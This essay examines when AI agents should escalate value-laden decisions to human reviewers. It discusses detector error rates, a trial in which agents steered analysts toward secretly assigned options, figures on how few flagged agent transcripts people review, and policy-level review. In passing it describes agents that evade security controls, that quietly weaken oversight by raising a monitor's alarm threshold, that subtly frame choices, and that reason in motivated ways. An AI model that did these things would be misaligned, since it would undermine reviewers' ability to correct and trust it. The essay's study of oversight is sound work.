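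The dilemmas also describe people who are about to die, and the researchers asked the models each time whether to escalate. Arunasalam and colleagues gave models everyday tasks, such as choosing a tip or a fruit basket, without offering the option to escalate, and the models almost never asked for input. An agent might therefore escalate nearly every life-and-death dilemma and still set a benefit deadline at four in the afternoon without comment.

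### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions in a month, of which 200 are value-laden. A detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would then receive 650 cases, of which 490 were flagged wrongly.

| | Sent to a person | Left to the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Technical | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
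| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The detector sends reviewers 650 cases, but only 160 of them, about a quarter, involve value judgements. It wrongly flags only one technical decision in twenty, but most of its flags are still false because there are 49 technical decisions for every value-laden one. Reviewers who find no value judgement in three cases out of four may stop reading carefully.

The same detector would seem much better in a job where value judgements were more common. If 2,000 of a content moderator's 10,000 decisions were value-laden, the detector would send reviewers 1,600 of those and 400 technical ones, so four-fifths of the cases they saw would be value judgements. A buyer who is told that a detector catches 80 per cent of value judgements can therefore predict little about what reviewers will see without knowing how common value judgements are in its own work.

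The organisation could make the detector more sensitive. Suppose it then catches 95 per cent of the value-laden decisions but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. Reviewers would receive 190 value-laden cases and 1,960 others. The number of missed cases would fall from 40 to 10, but people would have to do 1,500 more reviews, or 50 for each additional value judgement caught. If each review costs 5, the change is worthwhile only if missing a value judgement costs more than 250 on average. The organisation has to decide how bad a typical miss is without having seen the cases it missed.

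With the original detector, a random check of 300 unescalated decisions would find only one or two of the 40 missed cases on average, and more than a quarter of such checks would find none.

### The coding agent under three rules

Averages don't show which decisions each rule sends to a person. In this example, also invented, the coding agent is adding its payment feature, and a person sees only the decisions that one of three rules sends them.

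| Choice | Keyword rule | Confidence rule | Agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the log for 90 days | Acts | Acts | Probably acts |
| Put home addresses in the log | Acts | Acts | Probably asks |
| Leave out screen-reader support | Acts | Acts | Probably acts |
| Delete a folder of temporary files | Asks | Acts | Acts |
| Read 03/04 as 3 April | Acts | Asks | May ask |

The keyword rule stops the agent when its code contains "delete", "password", "medical" or "personal data". It flags the deletion of temporary files that nobody wants, but misses the retention setting, which is just the number 90. It also misses the home addresses, which get into the log because the agent records each failed request in full, using a line of code that contains none of the keywords. It can't catch the missing screen reader support because the agent wrote no code for it.

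Under the confidence rule, the agent stops to ask when it is less than 90 per cent sure. It is 97 per cent sure that ninety days is a normal setting, 96 per cent sure that the log will record what the developer asked for, and 95 per cent sure that the new screen works as described. All three estimates may be accurate, but they concern common practice and working code, not whether the company should keep the addresses at all. The agent stops only to ask a useful but purely factual question, whether dates in this project put the day first, because it is 70 per cent sure of the answer.

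An agent using its own judgement is most likely to ask about the addresses, since programmers often warn each other not to log personal information. The retention period looks like a detail its developer expects it to fill in, and guidance against unnecessary questions also discourages it from asking. It might notice the missing screen-reader support and add a few labels without mentioning that proper support would take another week. A different model, or the same model on another day, might ask about all three choices or none.

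All three rules together would send the temporary files, the date format and probably the addresses to a person. The retention period and the screen reader would probably still go unreviewed. Two rules that each missed 20 per cent of value judgements would together miss only 4 per cent if their misses were independent. But these rules miss the retention period for related reasons: it is a common setting with a familiar value and no alarming words near it.

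The developer could fix both problems by adding two lines to AGENTS.md, one requiring the agent to ask before it sets a retention period for customer data and one requiring every new screen to work with a screen reader. Both lines are easy to write once the developer has thought of these problems.

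## What human review adds, and other grounds for requiring it

Suppose the coding agent does stop and ask how long to keep customers' home addresses. The authority claim is that the developer who answers will choose better than the agent, or has more right to choose. These are different reasons for asking a person, and the person who would choose best may not be the one with the most right to choose.

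### Better judgement and the standing to decide

The claim that people judge values better than machines is empirical, so it could be true of today's models but not later ones, or of nurses but not traffic engineers. As a reason for human review, it also supports giving the decision to whoever judges best. A hospital that wanted only the wisest decision about a patient's treatment might ask an ethicist in another city who has never met her.

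A patient can refuse treatment even if an ethicist is wiser, because it is her body. She has standing, meaning the decision is hers to make. Judges also have standing because of their office, and voters because they are citizens.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues from standing. Her argument is meant to work even if AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts:

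1. Some people already have duties to those they decide about, as doctors do to patients and judges to defendants.
2. When such a decision could change someone's life, respect for that person requires a moral agent to take responsibility for it, knowing what it means for that particular life.
3. An AI system can make a prediction or a recommendation, but it can't take responsibility.
4. So handing the decision to AI fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

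Susienka calls taking this responsibility "bearing the moral weight". Her third premise rests on the view that AI lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. She quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wrote in 2021 that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not", and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of whoever makes it. A blood pressure reading is equally good whoever takes it, but the advice "you should forgive your father" carries more weight from a woman who has forgiven hers than from a language model. One can reply that the advice is right or wrong whoever gives it, and that her history is only a reason to listen.

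Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas as another defender of such a right. In his 2022 essay on AI and humanistic ethics, Tasioulas argues that how a decision is made can matter, in addition to the quality of the result.

Susienka also argues, less convincingly, that AI judges a person by statistics about other people, when that person deserves a judgement about their own case. But a good doctor also consults survival rates among similar patients before recommending an operation. The doctor adds responsibility for applying those rates to this patient, which is the point of Susienka's main argument.

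The argument is much too narrow to support the routing proposal. It concerns grave decisions about particular people, made by someone with a duty to them. Sending the developer a question about screen readers involves a person, but not one with the kind of standing Susienka describes.

Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka also argues that citizens who leave decisions to AI may lose their sense of responsibility for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the man in front of her has more reason to ask whether the law is too harsh than a judge who reads out a machine's sentence. This is a reason for people to keep making some decisions of each kind, but not every one.

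### When people are biased or inconsistent

People often judge badly, and experts may not notice. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that scientists' assessments of early research ideas change over time, although most AI systems that generate hypotheses treat these assessments as a fixed standard. If reviewers' judgments drift in the same way, an AI agent that asks about a customer's privacy might get a different answer in a different month.

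Such findings weaken the claim that people judge better. They can also make a right to a human decision worth very little, even though they don't remove anyone's standing. A defendant may not want a human judge if his country's courts have long treated people like him unfairly.

Susienka accepts this and would not stop such people from choosing an AI judge, which makes a human decision a right that its holder can waive. That works well when only one person has a stake, but in a criminal trial the victim may want a human judge even if the defendant doesn't. Susienka also fears that turning to AI means giving up on making human institutions fairer.

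A machine may not be fairer than a human. Susienka's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It wrongly labelled Black people as likely to reoffend more often than White people, and made the opposite error more often for White people. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and the dispute is largely about which definition of fairness to use. The choice between a human and a machine therefore depends on how each performs in practice, and a human reviewer may perform differently with a machine than alone.

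### Reviewers who follow the agent

In 2022, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed software look legitimate. There was already some evidence that advice from software can harm skilled work. According to The Transmitter, when 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool.

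People don't always defer to machines. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites decades of research in which some people relied on automation too much, some relied on it too little, and some rejected it after seeing it make mistakes.

In October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published a trial with AI agents, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 61 analysts experienced in working out causes from data, according to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty worked with the coding agent Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent. The analysts had to assess an advice programme for farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand or stop it.

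The task involved four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers secretly assigned each agent a random option to favour. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and change its position if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the favoured option in 86 per cent of the decisions, when about 50 per cent would be expected without any influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language report, gives the figure for each choice:

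| Choice | Decisions that matched the agent's assigned option |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare results | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate should cover | 81% |

Random assignment makes it possible to calculate how much the agent's support was worth. Let $a$ be the share of analysts who choose an option when the agent favours it, and $b$ the share who choose it when the agent favours its rival. If agents favour each option equally often, the share of decisions that match is

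$$m=\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad a-b=2m-1.$$

With $m=0.86$, the agent's support raised an option's share by 72 percentage points. Its effect on the final recommendation was only 18 points. Mediafax reports that 54 per cent of analysts recommended expanding the programme to all farms when the agent favoured that, compared with 36 per cent when it didn't. By then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, but the earlier choices could have affected those results.

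A supervisor who read only the final recommendation would therefore miss the stage where the agent had most influence. Some of the choices at that stage weren't purely technical. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of choosing whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A programme that persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Which measure is better depends partly on whether the cooperative cares more about total output or about farmers who are short of money.

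Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 52 per cent of those who answered a questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who said it had led, so an organisation can't find out whether its reviewers think independently by asking them.

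The 86 per cent figure probably overstates what happens in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered only one task. Both options were reasonable each time, so an analyst who accepted a good argument made no mistake. A persuasive colleague might have had a similar effect. Working with an agent may even have helped. Three of the 50 analysts who used one made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who didn't, though those 11 had less experience on average.

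Deference also changes when a review is worth its cost. The usual calculation assumes that the reviewer corrects every mistake. If the reviewer corrects only a share $r$ of them, and never spoils a correct decision, an agent with a chance $p$ of being right should ask only when

$$r\,(1-p)\,c_w > c_\ell,$$

where $c_w$ is the cost of a mistake and $c_\ell$ the cost of a review. At a cost of 50 for a mistake and 5 for a review, a perfect reviewer gave a threshold of 90 per cent. With a reviewer who corrects only one mistake in five, the agent should ask only when it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right.

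This calculation leaves out who has a right to decide. A patient, for example, has a right to decide about her treatment even if she always follows her doctor's advice. But a reviewer's signature may not be enough to respect the people a decision affects, and Susienka doubts that it is. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. A reviewer who lacks the power or the time to object can still take the blame when something goes wrong. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

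### How much people can review

Few organisations could give every decision this much attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

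Review for safety is far more selective. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, collects figures that companies have published. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but the monitors flag one or two in every thousand, so Apollo infers a total of between 50 and 100 million a week. People therefore review about one transcript in every one to two million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Apollo calculates that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of internal coding sessions went to further review.

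These reviewers look for agents that misbehave, for example by getting round a security control. The figures don't measure how often people consider an agent's value judgements, and employees also see some of its work while doing their own. When agents work at this scale, other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before a person reads any, so what the reviewers see depends largely on software.

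Companies also face pressure to review less. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A company that wants faster work will be tempted to reduce that wait by taking people out of the process.

Apollo found no published test of how well the human reviewers at these companies perform. It proposes planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens. For decisions that only people may approve, Apollo would plant flawed proposals and count how many the approvers reject. An organisation could use that count to estimate $r$ in the formula above.

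Such a test would work for value judgements only in clear cases. A company could plant a log that stores home addresses for no purpose and see whether anyone objects. But the choice between keeping data for thirty days or sixty couldn't be used as a test, because reasonable people would accept either.

### Options that settle the question

A reviewer can think carefully, reject the agent's advice and still have no say in the value question. Suppose the coding agent asks whether to keep the payment log for sixty or ninety days, and the developer picks sixty to protect customers' privacy. Both options leave home addresses in the log, and she might have said no if the agent had asked whether the log needed them.

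The question about sixty or ninety days is still "real" in Chiodo and colleagues' sense, because the answer changes the output. So is a route planner's question when it asks a driver to choose among three motorway routes and she would rather avoid motorways. Meeting their definition shows that she can influence the result, but not that she can influence the part of it she cares about.

An agent can also influence the answer without leaving anything out. If it asks, "Ninety days is standard; shall I keep it?", sixty sounds like an exception that needs a reason. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that under pressure, oversight can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. People who take its output as neutral information may adopt its values without noticing. If thousands of companies use the same model, its suggestion of ninety days could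 become the normal retention period in an industry without anyone having chosen it.

The facts that an agent reports may be slanted too. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments that gave agents identical numbers but different descriptions of what they represented. Depending on the description, some agents might run more analyses, choose different specifications or use the evidence selectively until it supported the conclusion they had favoured from the start. The paper claims strong evidence that framing moved results towards the agents' prior beliefs, but only suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. Slanted reporting is a problem for any plan in which people make value judgements using facts supplied by machines, because a manager who weighs leaks against payment faults can't correct for a slanted estimate of how likely a leak is.

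An organisation could hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has answered. That would protect her from its arguments, but it wouldn't supply a missing option. An open question, such as "What should this log contain, and for how long?", would let her remove the addresses. It would also take longer to answer, and she would have to know what a payment log normally contains.

### Severity, irreversibility, legal authority and disagreement

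An organisation could require human review on grounds other than whether a decision involves values, such as how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, who has the legal authority to decide, or whether the people affected disagree.

Apollo's report uses the first two of these grounds. It wants AI companies to list the decisions that they will never delegate to AI agents, and suggests some candidates:

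- approving a costly training run;
- deploying a model inside or outside the company;
- weakening the oversight of AI agents;
- choosing which saved version of a model to develop further;
- pausing development because of a risk assessment;
- retiring a model.

Pistillo and colleagues chose these decisions because a wrong one could have severe effects or be hard to reverse. Some of them, such as which saved version to develop, could be largely technical. Most are also easy to recognise, which value judgements often aren't. For example, a large training run needs many chips, and a company can prevent it from starting without a named person's approval. "Weakening the oversight of AI agents" is harder to recognise, because an agent that raises a monitor's alarm threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 might describe the change as a way to reduce false alarms.

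The coding agent's choices come out differently on each ground:

| Choice | Severe if wrong? | Irreversible? | Does someone have authority over it? | Do those affected disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the log for 90 days | Possibly | Only after a leak | Perhaps a privacy officer | Probably |
| Put home addresses in the log | Possibly | Only after a leak | Perhaps a privacy officer | Probably |
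| Leave out screen-reader support | Yes, for blind customers | No | Perhaps the law | Probably |
| Delete a folder of temporary files | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read 03/04 as 3 April | Seldom | Seldom | No | No |

Requiring human review when the potential harm is severe would cover dangerous technical decisions, which the routing proposal would leave to the agent. But the agent has to estimate the harm, and for a leaked address the estimate depends on whether it considers the average customer or one hiding from a violent former partner.

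Irreversibility is the easiest ground for software to check, at least for actions such as deleting a file. Here the check would flag only the deletion of the temporary files. It would miss the retention period because anyone can change that later by editing one line, even though the change wouldn't recover addresses already stolen. A rule that also covered irreversible consequences would catch more, but the agent would have to foresee the theft.

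Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. That response might be fast enough for a setting that someone can restore, but a person has to approve an irreversible action before it happens.

Legal authority also determines whom the agent should ask. If company rules make a privacy officer responsible for retention periods, the agent should ask her, not the developer. This ground comes closest to the argument from standing. Laws that limit automation also rely on it, since some of them depend on whether an official has discretion. Its weakness is that most small design choices haven't been assigned to anyone. Anthropic reports from its research on Claude Code that people decide what to build and the agent decides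 how. Retention, logging and screen-reader support all look like matters of how to build, so the agent would settle all three under that division.

The same research found that subject knowledge helped people use the agent effectively, but coding skill did not. This suggests, but doesn't show, that a privacy officer who can't program might review the log better than the developer.

Disagreement is the ground for review closest to the reason for calling a decision value-laden. It would direct reviewers to the log and the screen reader rather than the date format. But blind customers aren't present when the agent writes the code, so the agent has to predict their objections from complaints, laws or earlier disputes. Reviewing decisions because people disagree about them would also flag programmers' arguments about how to indent code, and would miss harms that the people affected don't know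 about.

In this example, severity, authority and disagreement could each separate the three choices that deserve attention from the other two, while irreversibility identifies only the temporary files. But an agent could apply the first three grounds only if it already knew whom each choice affects or who is responsible for it. The grounds work best in combination. Severity and irreversibility together determine what a person must approve in advance, and legal authority determines who that person is. Disagreement is a good reason for a discussion, but it needn't happen while an agent waits.

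### Reviewing the policy once

Green proposed reviewing the oversight arrangement as a whole instead of relying on individual reviewers. He argued that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both. Susienka similarly leaves the public to decide, through deliberation, which decisions must stay with people.

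A software company could do this on a smaller scale. Six people, including the privacy officer and a blind customer, might meet for two hours and agree that logs must not contain home addresses, that other customer data must be deleted after thirty days, and that every new screen must work with a screen reader. The meeting would take 12 person-hours. If the agent would otherwise send people 200 questions a month, at five minutes each, answering them would take nearly 17 hours a month.

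The meeting also improves the decision. People with a stake in it can attend, which they can't do when a question appears on one developer's screen. They can propose options that the agent would never have offered, though they lose some of this advantage if they start from a draft the agent wrote. Every customer then gets the same treatment, regardless of an individual reviewer's opinion at the time.

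Someone still has to check whether the agent follows the policy and whether the policy is any good. Random checks help with both if reviewers look at all kinds of finished work, including choices the policy doesn't mention, and examine the code before they read the agent's explanation. The company can plant known violations to measure how many the reviewers catch. Regular checks also keep people in practice at these judgements, which partly answers Susienka's worry about people who stop making decisions.

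Appeals draw on knowledge that nobody inside the company has. A blind customer will discover on the first day that she can't use the new payment screen, and an applicant in California will notice that the benefit form closed at four in the afternoon local time. But people can appeal only against problems they can see. A customer won't know that her address is stored in a log until it leaks, so the company has to rely on random checks to find such problems. Appeals and random checks both come too late if the agent has done something that can't be undone, such as deleting someone's only family photographs.

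A bad policy can also produce more appeals than reviewers can handle. Pistillo and colleagues point out that at 50 reviews a week, clearing 5,000 flags would take almost two years. If 5,000 customers appealed against the same policy, the company would do better to suspend it than to answer the appeals one by one.

This arrangement suits choices that come up often, affect many people in a similar way and do harm that someone will notice in time to correct. Retention periods and screen readers mostly fit this description. The arrangement fails when the policy is wrong for a particular case, or when it doesn't cover the case and nobody notices. For example, a customer who is being harassed with false orders may need the payment log as evidence for the police, but the agent deletes it on the thirtieth day, as the policy requires. Or the company might add a voice assistant, which deaf customers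 can't use. The policy mentions only screens, so the agent may see no reason to ask.

Appeals and reviews of single cases can also miss small harms to many people. If a default setting costs each of a million customers a few cents, probably none of them will appeal, and a reviewer who checks one account will see nothing wrong. A policy can also stay in force after the agreement behind it has ended, so people need to reconsider it on a set date even if nobody has complained.

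Policy review probably gives customers as much say as they could reasonably expect over choices that affect customers in general, but it does less for someone facing a grave decision about her in particular. A bank may have a carefully debated rule for closing accounts when it suspects fraud, and its software may correctly apply the rule to a woman whose wages arrive tomorrow. On Susienka's argument, she could still ask for someone to consider what closing the account would do to her. An appeal can provide that if the person who hears it has time to look at her case and the power to keep the account open.
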